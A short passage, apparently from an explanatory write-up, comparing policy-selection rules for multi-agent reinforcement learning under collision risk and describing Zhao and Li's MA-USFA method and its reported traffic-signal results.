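| 1 | 7.07 | 31.24 | 31.18 | 30.33 |

Choosing separately worked best when collisions were impossible, and it earned steadily less as they became more likely. This is partly because the test penalises collisions but leaves them out of the features, so the stored values can't predict them. When the agents' target resources were in separate regions, choosing separately earned about 38 at every setting, while switching together earned about 23.

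In MA-USFA, Zhao and Li's own method, each agent's value network takes its teammates' goals as an input, and a second network learns which stored policy each agent should follow. The method trains once on a range of goals and needs no adaptation to a new one. It came close to the better of the two simple rules at every setting, though it fell slightly short of switching together in the last three rows. Zhao and Li also report that it beat both rules on a simulated network of 196 traffic signals in Manhattan. The goals changed in these tests but the number of agents did not, so they give little evidence of how well the method works when teams grow.
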